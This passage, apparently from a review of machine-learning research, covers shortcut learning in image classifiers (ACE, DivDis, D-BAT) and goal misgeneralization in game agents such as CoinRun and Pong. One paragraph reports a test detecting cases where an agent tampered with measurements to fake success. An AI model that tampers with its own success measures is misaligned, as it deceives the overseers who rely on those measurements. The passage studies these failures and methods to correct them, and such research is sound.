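Suppose there are 100 unlabeled faces and the user assumes a mix rate of at least 0.2. Then the concept and the shortcut disagree in at least 20 photos, or at least 10 of each kind if the two kinds of disagreement are equally common. Early in training, the heads differ slightly because they started from different random weights. The table shows possible probabilities for one photo of each type.

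| Photo | Head 1, "happy" | Head 2, "happy" | Happy, then sad | Sad, then happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, SAD | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Not smiling, HAPPY | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Smiling, HAPPY | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Not smiling, SAD | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

For the first photo, 0.42 is the first head's probability of "happy" (0.70) times the second head's probability of "sad" (0.60). ACE ranks all 100 photos by each of the last two columns and takes the top 10 from each. It then trains the first head to predict "happy" and the second to predict "sad" on one set, and the reverse on the other. If the heads' probabilities of "happy" for the first photo reach 0.90 and 0.10, its loss falls from 0.87 to 0.21. The remaining 80 photos add nothing to the loss, so the heads can agree on them without raising it.

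If the face and the word conflict in 30 photos, ACE selects 20 of them and misses 10, which does little harm. But if they conflict in only 10, at least half of the 20 photos it selects are ordinary ones, such as smiling faces marked HAPPY, and ACE trains the heads to disagree on those too. To reduce early mistakes, Daniels and colleagues start with a bound of zero and raise it gradually during training.

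They also use a variant for data in which one kind of disagreement is much rarer than the other. It selects the 20 most likely cases from both kinds together instead of requiring 10 of each, so it doesn't force disagreements that don't exist. But it also can't rule out a pair of rules that disagree in only one direction, as requiring 10 of each would. The last two rules in the earlier table are such a pair, since "both" answers "sad" whenever the two differ.

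The three methods place different demands on the 100 photos. The figure for DivDis assumes that each head calls half of them happy.

| Method | Photos on which the heads should disagree | Mix rates at which the correct pair has the lowest possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 50 | 0.5 |
| D-BAT | 100 | 1.0 |
| ACE with a bound of 0.2 | At least 20 | 0.2 or more |

Daniels and colleagues prove a general version of the result in the last column. They note that the guarantee is weak because other pairs may have an equally low loss. ERM also meets this guarantee, since any two rules that fit the labeled data have the lowest possible loss on that data.

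### Results with a complete correlation

*Diversify and Disambiguate* tested DivDis on Waterbirds and CelebA after removing the minority groups from the training data. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Intended concept and spurious feature | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird, background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Open mouth, lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive, smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
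| Wavy hair, high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup, big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |

DivDis did much better than the other two methods on three of the five tasks, but worse than ERM on wavy hair. Only DivDis had unlabeled photos that broke the correlation and up to 16 labeled photos for choosing a head. In a fairer comparison, the competing methods also had some labeled target photos. DivDis with four of these did better than ERM or DFR with 128, although ERM and DFR still did not use the unlabeled photos.

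Most of the gain comes from training the heads to differ from each other. When the researchers instead trained two networks independently on the altered Waterbirds dataset and used target labels to choose the better one, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%, probably because both networks had learned much the same rule.

The gain was smaller for a shortcut that occurred naturally in the data. Chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show the thin tube that doctors insert to treat it, so a classifier may detect the tube instead of the condition. DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737 among patients without a tube, who most need a diagnosis, while the AUC stayed at about 0.90 among patients with one.

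Pagliardini and colleagues found that D-BAT brought large gains on artificial images, but in one task the size of the gain depended on the unlabeled images. That task used images like those of Shah and colleagues, which join a digit to a car or truck. ERM scored 50.0%, which is chance. D-BAT's better network reached 73.3% when the unlabeled images also showed cars and trucks, but only 58.0% when they showed other subjects, such as frogs and cats. In a task with colored digits, D-BAT scored about 90% whether or not the unlabeled images showed the same digits as the test.

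An earlier method needs no target data. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), Teney and colleagues train many models on the same labeled examples and penalize similarity between their gradients, which measure how each model's answer would change if its input changed slightly. This pushes the models to depend on different parts of the input.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* compared the two approaches on collages of four small pictures, where each picture alone predicted the label perfectly. The table shows the highest accuracy any model or head reached on each part of the collage, and the accuracy of a model trained with enough information to learn that part.

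| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle or other object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teney's method, 16 models | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Neither Teney's method nor DivDis did much better than chance on the hardest part. Teney's method, with up to 96 models, did better than DivDis on the original collages. But when the researchers doubled the height and width of the images, 16 of its models learned only the digit, while DivDis scored about as well as before.

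### Tests at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on six datasets in which the concept and the shortcut were perfectly correlated in the training data. Three were artificial: points on a grid, digits joined to clothing, and digits joined to vehicles. The others were altered versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and a text task in which words such as "never" accompany contradictions. They did not include HappyFaces. They tested target data with mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, and repeated each test three times. They scored each method by how well its two heads recognized the two concepts, relative to ERM.

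DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0, as their penalties would suggest, and both got worse as the rate moved away from those values. ACE with a bound of 0.1 beat the other methods when the true rate was 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, ACE beat the other methods at rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at 0.1 and 0.25, where its assumption was false.

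So ACE also has a range in which it works well, although the user can move that range. Setting the bound too low is safe in theory but reduces accuracy in practice, probably because the heads then learn from only a few of the useful photos.

Two years earlier, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern for DivDis and D-BAT. On images that joined digits to vehicles, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from each method's best mix rate. Changing the weight of the penalty or adding more candidates did not recover the lost accuracy. As the mix rate approached zero, both methods fell to chance, because the target data no longer contained exceptions.

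This supports the criticism of the two older methods but provides no evidence about ACE. The ACE results come from people with a commercial interest in the method. Armstrong and Gorman are two of the paper's six authors, Aligned AI partly funded the work, and the paper describes ACE as patent pending. The most favorable comparison also depends on choosing a bound that suits the data.

Daniels and colleagues suggest choosing the bound without target labels by training ACE with a range of bounds and keeping the highest one before the loss on held-out data rises sharply. The loss should rise then because ACE has started to force disagreements that don't exist. This gave a strong signal on the artificial images and a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA. However, the researchers knew the true mix rate when they decided how large a rise was acceptable, and they acknowledge that the rule is somewhat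 ad hoc. The method also requires many training runs.

Once the user has set the bound, held-out loss is a good guide to other choices, such as when to stop training. Daniels and colleagues found that the combined loss on labeled and unlabeled data tracked ACE's test accuracy almost perfectly. They found almost no relation between DivDis's test accuracy and its loss on labeled data like the training data when the shortcut and the concept were completely correlated. This makes sense, because a head that relies entirely on the shortcut gets every labeled example right. *Diversify and Disambiguate* had suggested that accuracy on such labeled data was enough for tuning DivDis, but it based this mainly on data where the correlation was incomplete.

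They also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds, where some training photos break the correlation.

| Method | Average accuracy, bird | Average accuracy, background | Worst-group accuracy, bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound of 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound of 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ERM | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |

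ACE with the higher bound was much better at recovering the background as a separate concept. Its three-point lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is weak evidence, since DivDis had a standard deviation of 8.1 points. The scores also depend on the setup. DivDis's developers had reported a worst-group accuracy of 81.0% on Waterbirds when they tuned it by average accuracy, 13 points higher than here. Group DRO and DFR both exceed 90% on this dataset with group labels, so developers who have them have little reason to use ACE.

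A text experiment tested ACE at a low mix rate. The classifier had to tell real successes from cases in which an agent had tampered with the measurements, which made up about 10% of the untrusted examples. ACE beat DivDis on both datasets but did not beat a method that looks for inconsistent measurements. On one dataset, it came within one point of that method's AUC without using the separate measurements, which might be an advantage if an agent's tampering never made them inconsistent.

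### Do the candidates match human concepts?

ACE trains its heads to give confident answers, which pushes the boundary between "happy" and "sad" into regions with few photos. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries between human concepts also lie in such regions. They appeal to the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured.

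The assumption fits the words in HappyFaces well, because no photo has a word halfway between HAPPY and SAD. It fits smiles less well, because some are faint. It would fail for a concept such as "adult". People do not change visibly on their eighteenth birthday, so a method that looks for gaps would find none at the legal boundary.

One of the six datasets was especially favorable to this assumption. *Diversify and Disambiguate* had used a simple task with points spread evenly over a square, where either the horizontal or the vertical position could predict the label. Daniels and colleagues moved the points into four tight clusters with wide gaps between them. On the original version, DivDis with 20 heads found many boundaries that fit the labels, including a diagonal one that mixed the two positions. Without gaps, far more boundaries may fit the labels than there are named concepts.

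The heads may also disagree about something irrelevant. In HappyFaces, both heads could learn to classify by the word, but one could change its answer when the person wears glasses. If nobody in the labeled photos wears glasses, both heads fit the labels perfectly. Daniels and colleagues list this as a fundamental limitation, since disagreement doesn't always lead to the intended concept.

Benoit and colleagues prove a stronger version of this point. For n target images with two possible labels, there can be 2n − 1 candidates that all fit the training data, with any two agreeing on at most half of the target images. Even so, it's possible that none of them gets more than half of those images right. For example, if two photos should both be labelled "happy", the three candidates could answer happy–sad, sad–happy and sad–sad. Any two agree on at most one photo, and none gets both right. Diversity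 therefore can't guarantee a useful candidate, though the theorem doesn't show that training would produce candidates like these.

The rest depends on which rules the network learns easily. When Benoit and colleagues tried different architectures and kinds of pretraining, the second-best choice was 10 to 20 points worse than the best, and no network was best on both datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict which choice would do well. In another experiment with D-BAT, they kept the labeled images fixed and changed only the unlabeled ones. A fully connected network scored 89.2% with one unlabeled set and 55.4% with the other, while a convolutional network scored 56.7% and 77.0%. A developer would therefore have to choose the network and the unlabeled images together.

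Training more candidates did not help in their tests. On Waterbirds with a complete correlation, they used the second-best network for each method and measured the worst-group accuracy of the best candidate. It was 57.1% for D-BAT with any number of candidates from two to five, and stayed between 48% and 52% for DivDis. On the collages with four predictive pictures, however, DivDis did better with four heads than with two. ACE becomes more complicated with more heads, because F heads can disagree in 2^F − 2 ways, which is 2 for two heads, 14 for four and 1,022 for ten. All of ACE's reported experiments used two heads.

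### Choosing among the candidates

Someone still has to decide which candidate is the intended concept. *Diversify and Disambiguate* describes three ways to do this:

- ask for labels on the target photos where the heads disagree most;
- ask for labels on randomly chosen target photos;
- compare heatmaps of the regions that each head uses, which needs no target labels.

The first way needs very few labels when the candidates are good. On images that joined a digit to a vehicle, one label was enough to identify the better head, while random selection worked with about 32 because the heads agree on many random images. The heatmaps also worked on these images, showing that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Like regions marked by hand, heatmaps would help less where the two features overlap.

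The paper also proves how many random labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ:

m = 2 · ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

Choosing the best head takes more labels when the next best has a similar error rate. With two heads whose error rates differ by 50 percentage points, 36 labels are enough to pick the better one with a 95% chance of success. With a difference of 20 points, the number rises to 220. These figures are cautious, and the real number may be much lower.

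Labels can't help if neither candidate is the intended concept. The person would choose the less bad one, perhaps without realizing that both were wrong. Much of the published evidence also doesn't test this selection step. Benoit and colleagues always selected the best candidate using the correct answers, and Daniels and colleagues used test labels to match heads to concepts.

### Disagreement on ImageNet

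Most of these experiments used small images or only two classes. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) tried DivDis and D-BAT on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photos and 1,000 classes. They trained five models from the same pretrained network, changing only the last two layers. For each method, the table shows the accuracy of the models' averaged predictions on ImageNet-A, a set of photos that standard networks often misclassify.

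| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| One model | 37.9% |
| Five models trained independently | 39.9% |
| DivDis | 36.3% |
| D-BAT | 37.8% |
| Scalable Ensemble Diversification | 43.0% |

DivDis and D-BAT did worse than five ordinary models. The models trained with these methods hardly differed from one another. On slightly corrupted ImageNet photos, five of them gave an average of only 1.04 different answers per photo. The methods may have done worse because they failed to create disagreement at this scale, so disagreement itself could still help.

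Rubinstein and colleagues did better with their Scalable Ensemble Diversification method, which needs no target data. It encourages the models to disagree on training photos that are hard for them to classify, and it saves time by comparing only two randomly chosen models at each step. However, the experiment measured accuracy on unusual photos and didn't test whether any model had separated a particular concept from its shortcut. In labeled data like that of HappyFaces, the hard photos might be blurred or poorly lit, but none would show a smiling face marked SAD.

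## Why does a game agent pursue the wrong goal?

Goal misgeneralization in a game agent is like a shortcut in an image classifier. The agent plays skillfully but pursues a proxy goal that worked as well as the intended one only in training.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game that generates its own levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall. Their agents saw only the picture on the screen and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach.

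The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies in the test levels, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The training levels had many different layouts, which taught the agents to handle new ones. But this variety couldn't teach them to look for the coin, because in training the coin was always at the right-hand end.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in some training levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past the coin, and larger shares reduced it further.

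The same 2% share of exceptions was not enough for the image classifiers in Delzer and Bender's symmetric tests. One reason may be that the game agent had 2,000 exceptions among its 100,000 levels, while each minority group in the image tests had only 8 training images, which a network can easily memorize.

### Reaching the coin by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it anyway because it lies on the agent's path. If this happened in 40% of the test levels, the agent would average 4 points out of 10, which would look like partial success. An agent that averaged 5.5 points would be reaching the coin in only a quarter of the levels where the first agent missed it.

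To measure this effect, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Even the agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed the visible coin less often than that. The coin therefore seems to have influenced them somewhat, although they usually ran past it.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found no such influence. (This is not the Shah who studied simplicity bias.) Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. The two teams used different training methods, and the second team's agents remembered earlier frames, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

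### How much variation is enough?

Shah and colleagues also varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level during training. They trained with ten random seeds and tested each agent on 1,000 levels. When the coin was somewhere in the last 20% of each training level, the agents learned to reach coins anywhere in the test levels, including in parts where they had never seen one during training.

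The two experiments added different kinds of variety, and both kinds worked in CoinRun. Langosco's team moved the coin to any reachable place in a few levels. Shah's team moved it a short distance in many levels. They chose its position in steps of 10%, so if the steps included both ends, the coin was short of the end in about two-thirds of the levels.

Moving the goal short distances during training was less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed anywhere within larger and larger regions around the corner. The agents got better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but they continued to use the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted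 the cheese's exact position. A developer therefore can't assume that a little variation will be enough in one game just because it was enough in another.

### Color, shape and keys

In CoinRun and the first maze, the proxy goal was a place or a direction. A second maze experiment removed that possibility by putting the target, a yellow diagonal line, in a random position in each training maze. The test mazes had a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where it had to pass through the red line to get there.

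The agent takes this shortcut when recognizing its target, much as a classifier may recognize a cat by its texture instead of its shape. The training mazes would have looked the same if the developers had wanted an agent that collects yellow things.

In the third game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. With 4 keys and 8 chests, for example, every key can earn a reward, so an agent should collect them all. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. With 8 keys and 4 chests, the last 4 keys are useless, and collecting them only delays the reward.

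The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which were only pictures of the ones it already had.

Unlike the coin and the end of the level, keys and rewards were not perfectly correlated in training. An agent that collected keys and never visited a chest would have earned nothing. But keys were scarcer than chests, so an agent strongly attracted to keys did well as long as it also visited some chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn such proxy goals because these goals provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal, or because the features that identify them are simpler.

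### A wrong goal or a lack of skill?

An agent that fails in a new situation may have the wrong goal, or it may lack the skill to act well there. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which has to visit colored spheres in a certain order in a simulated three-dimensional world. During training, it can often follow a partner that visits them in the correct order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lacked the skill to cope and got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it pursued the wrong goal, steering skillfully around the obstacles but following that partner from one penalty to the next. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though its input included the rewards it had just received.

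Langosco and colleagues turn this distinction into a calculation. They compare two explanations of an agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first is the probability of the path if the agent is trying to reach some goal R, averaged over all possible goals. The second is its probability if the agent is a "device" that follows a fixed rule d, such as "turn left at a wall", averaged over all such rules. The weights η(R) and η(d) are the probabilities of each goal and rule before seeing the path. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the first probability is higher than the second on average but the agent still earns little reward.

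They tested the calculation on a 20-by-20 grid. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Seeking a goal | Following a fixed rule | Probability of goal-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| To the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Random wandering from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 6.74% |
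| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The second path is goal misgeneralization, and the third is a lack of skill. The calculation separates them correctly, but this was an easy test because the researchers wrote the rules that produced the paths. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger games. For CoinRun, they measured skill more simply, by counting how often an agent died or got stuck in levels like those it had trained on.

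Shah and colleagues add a condition. In their definition, goal misgeneralization requires that

- the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation;
- its behavior doesn't achieve that goal;
- its behavior does achieve some other goal.

Suppose an agent that can't climb runs past a coin at the top of a ladder and continues to the end of the level. The first team's definition could count this as goal misgeneralization, but the second counts it as a lack of skill. Shah's team considers an agent capable of a task if it can learn the task quickly compared with an agent that starts from scratch. They call this definition provisional. It doesn't require the agent to want anything or to store a goal anywhere in its network.

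### Which wrong goal?

The same behavior can fit several proxy goals. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to go to the wall where the coin always was. To find out, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, the agent kept moving right and went through.

The agent's moves did not always match its own network's estimates of future reward. The training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains two outputs of the network together: an "actor" that chooses the moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come. The actor learns from the critic's estimates. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. In the levels with a passable wall, the estimate was highest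 just before the wall, but the actor kept the agent running.

So the actor had learned "move right", the critic had learned something closer to "reach the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin". The researchers conclude that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned to value the right one.

### Pong and the opponent's paddle

Researchers designed the coin and maze levels to produce this failure, but they had used the Atari game Pong for years without noticing a shortcut in it. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the shortcut after building an agent whose decisions people could read. In one game state they examined, the agent chose its move by comparing its paddle's height with its opponent's, and it seemed largely to ignore the ball.

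The opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

Delfosse and colleagues then hid the opponent's paddle, which kept playing, and retested ordinary agents trained on the normal game. The agents' scores fell to about the level of random play. An agent trained with no information about the opponent did well in both versions, so seeing the paddle wasn't necessary for playing well.

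Heatmaps had not revealed the problem because they show where the important pixels are, not how the agent uses them. For the ordinary agents, they showed that the ball and both paddles mattered to decisions, as people would expect of a good player.

Delfosse and colleagues call this a misaligned goal, but the shortcut seems to lie at least partly in perception, because the agent uses the paddle to work out where the ball is. When the paddle is hidden, the agent doesn't competently pursue another goal, so under the definition Shah's team uses, the failure looks more like a lack of skill.

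In Kangaroo, another Atari game that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the problem is instead a badly designed reward. The player is supposed to climb up and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to learn to punch monkeys.

### Simpler games, lower scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by an overlapping team, looked for similar failures across Atari games. The researchers changed values in the games' memory to make the games easier or to alter details that shouldn't matter. An agent that fails at a harder game may just lack the skill, but that explanation is less convincing when the new game is easier.

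The six kinds of agents tested all learn from the screen and were trained only on the original games. The table shows typical scores for two of them, PPO and IMPALA, before and after the change.

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway | All the cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes line up and stop moving | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
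| Kangaroo | No dangerous monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing | Player is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

Blüml and colleagues compare games with different scoring by subtracting the score of random play and calculating the change as a percentage. If random play scores about −20.7 in both versions of Pong, PPO's score drops by 85% by this measure. IMPALA was the most robust of the six, and it still averaged above expert human players on the modified games, but its score fell by more than 50% in 10 of the 15 games that people also played in the study.

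About 130 people took part, with at least eight for each game. They practiced the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a modified version for another 15. Scores rose from the original to the modified version in 13 of the 15 games, sharply in 11. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added two police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change replaced the maze. All the agents tested on the modified Bank Heist scored zero.

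This comparison is good evidence that most of the changes don't make the games harder for people, but it exaggerates the difference between people and agents. The participants always played the modified version last and could learn while playing, but the agents could not learn during the test. The participants were also beginners with plenty of room to improve, whereas the agents had trained on 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at 60 frames per second. The researchers had chosen games and changes where most agents did worse and where they expected people to do at least as well, so the figure of 10 out of 15 doesn't show how often agents fail when a game gets simpler.

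A drop in performance doesn't always show that an agent relied on a shortcut. The PPO agents saw the games in gray, so a red boxer appeared in an unfamiliar shade, and they may have failed to recognize it, as a network may fail to recognize tumor cells in a new stain. In Kangaroo, the change removed the monkeys that agents had learned to punch, so the agents lost a source of points. The clearest cases are those like Pong, where researchers have identified the feature the agent relied on.

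### How this differs from image classification

Shah and colleagues also apply their definition to image classifiers. In the husky and wolf example, the intended goal is to detect wolves, the proxy goal is to detect snow, and the skill is detecting features in images. Langosco and colleagues consider goals and skills hard to separate in a classifier. They argue that in a game, skill roughly means understanding how the game works, and the goal corresponds to what earns a reward. An agent can therefore have a shortcut in its goal, as in CoinRun, or in its perception, as in Pong. The consequences can also differ, because an agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach situations that an unskilled one never would.

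A second difference is that an agent's behavior affects which situations it learns from. An image classifier trains on the same photos on every pass through the training data, whatever it has learned so far. An agent that has learned to run right spends most of its time on the right side of the level and gets little practice at turning back for a coin.

An agent's behavior can also create situations that were missing from training. In one of the games that Shah and colleagues designed, apples earn a point, monsters take one away, and shields earn nothing but let the agent destroy monsters. Agents trained on games of 25 steps learned to collect shields, because monsters were almost always present that early. In games of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps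 had practiced without monsters and did almost as well as those trained on 200.

Another of their games has no separate test phase. The agent learns while it plays, in a world that never resets, and earns a point for each tree it chops. New trees grow faster when more trees are standing. The chance of a new one is about 29% per step with nine trees, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster always earned more, so nothing distinguished "chop as fast as possible" from "chop sustainably". Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the one-in-a-million chance to zero, the trees died out and the agent never recovered.

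## Can a game agent be trained to pursue the intended goal?

The simplest way to prevent goal misgeneralization is to add training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behavior. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels reduced the problem substantially. But to use this method, a developer must know what the proxy goal is, build levels that separate the two goals, and reward the agent correctly in them. Researchers have proposed other methods for cases where at least one of these conditions doesn't hold.

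### The ACE agent in CoinRun

An agent may face new levels in which nothing tells it whether it has succeeded. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to solve this problem with ACE, the method that Aligned AI also uses for image classifiers. Their agent learned in five steps:

1. It trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, which gave it examples of situations that earned the reward and situations that didn't. Each example consisted of the last two frames, with a gray bar at the top whose shade showed the agent's action.
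2. It explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places. It moved mainly right, received no reward, and saved the images from the first 50 steps.
3. ACE compared these images with the examples from training and produced two hypotheses about what earns the reward. One matched "reach the right-hand end" and the other matched "get the coin".
4. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each hypothesis and chose the hypothesis that was correct.
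5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

Steps 1 to 4 resemble the HappyFaces task. The rewarded and unrewarded situations correspond to the labeled photos, and the 50 new levels correspond to the unlabeled ones. Two candidates fit the labels equally well, and the person's answer determines which one is selected.

Armstrong and colleagues also built a "prudent" agent that maximizes the average of the two hypotheses instead of having a person choose between them. They compared both agents with a standard agent trained for 200 million steps, as in Langosco and colleagues' experiment, and with a simple program that randomly moved right, jumped right or moved down to the right. The table shows how often each got the coin in 50,000 levels where the coin was placed at random.

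| Agent | Learned from the new kind of level | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Random rightward movement | No | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | No | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | Yes | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with one human choice | Yes | 71.70% |

The ACE agent's behavior shifted toward getting the coin. In one level, both agents jumped over the coin, but the ACE agent turned back for it while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. In another, the coin lay just in front of some monsters. The standard agent stayed on the left, apparently because it couldn't get past the monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin and ended the level before the monsters reached the agent.

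The prudent agent may score lower because touching the coin ends the level. To earn both rewards, an agent has to run to the right-hand end first and then come back to the coin, which gives it more chances to die or get stuck. Pursuing every candidate goal therefore can't always safely replace asking which one is correct.

### Did ACE solve the problem?

Armstrong and colleagues subtitle their paper "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation" and describe the result as a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent. They get this figure by subtracting the score of random rightward movement from both agents' scores, which leaves 16.20 points for the ACE agent and 3.63 for the standard one. With or without the subtraction, ACE scored 12.57 points higher. The standard agent missed the coin in 40.87% of the levels, so ACE recovered a little under a third of the coins the standard agent missed.

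The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28.30% of the levels. Some of these misses may reflect a lack of skill rather than the wrong goal, because monsters or lava could have killed the agent on its way to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues did not include an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, which would have shown how high a score was possible. If such an agent got the coin in 75% of levels, ACE would have nearly solved this version of CoinRun, but if it got the coin in 98%, much of the problem would remain.

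The comparison was also uneven because only the ACE agents practiced on the new levels. Their extra 100,000 steps were one two-thousandth of the standard agent's training, so they probably did little for general skills such as jumping. But they could have helped in situations that never occurred in training, such as being at the wall without a coin. A fairer control would have been a standard agent that practiced for the same time and was rewarded for reaching the right-hand end. The prudent agent provides a partial check because it presumably had similar practice with a different reward, and it scored six points lower.

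With 50,000 test levels, chance differences between levels would change a score by only about 0.2 points. But reinforcement learning results can also vary a lot between training runs, and the paper gives a single score for each agent.

Other researchers couldn't easily check the result. The paper calls ACE a proprietary algorithm and doesn't explain how it produced the two hypotheses, the step everything else depends on. Two years later, Daniels and colleagues published the method ACE uses for classifiers.

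Kahn's (2023) *Fortune* article, *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, made the result sound stronger than it was. It attributed the 59% score to "the previous best AI software", but the score came from the ordinary agent that Armstrong and colleagues had trained for comparison, with no protection against goal misgeneralization. The article also doesn't mention that a person chose between the hypotheses. It reports that Aligned AI, which has a commercial interest in ACE, had just raised $730,000. Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with only half of the 50 levels.

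### What remains of the old goal

ACE's last step assumes that training on the correct goal will replace the wrong one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give reason for caution. They trained agents for 3 million steps in small mazes to find an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps to find a different object. To test the agents, they put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, which included colors and shapes from neither stage of training.

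The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When Brown and Young gave every object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. After the second stage, agents still favored features of their first target, even when the second target had none of those features. If the two targets shared a feature, such as color, the agents came to favor it more strongly and learned much less about the second target's other feature.

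This may matter for ACE because "go right" and "get the coin" overlap in many levels. When the coin is ahead of the agent, running right still earns the new reward, so the extra training may leave part of the old habit in place. This is only a possible reason for some of the missed coins, because Brown and Young did not test ACE and studied objects rather than a direction of movement. A developer who retrains an agent should still check its behavior in levels unlike those used in retraining.

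### Minimax regret training

Sometimes a developer can reward the agent correctly in any level but doesn't know which levels would expose a proxy goal. If such levels are rare, an agent that fails in them can still earn a nearly perfect average reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues propose training that searches for these levels and uses them more often.

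Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the training mazes. In the other 1%, the cheese is somewhere off the route to the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 points, only 1% less than an agent that always finds the cheese. Training that stops slightly short of the maximum reward might produce either agent.

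Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got there. For a policy π in a level θ, it is

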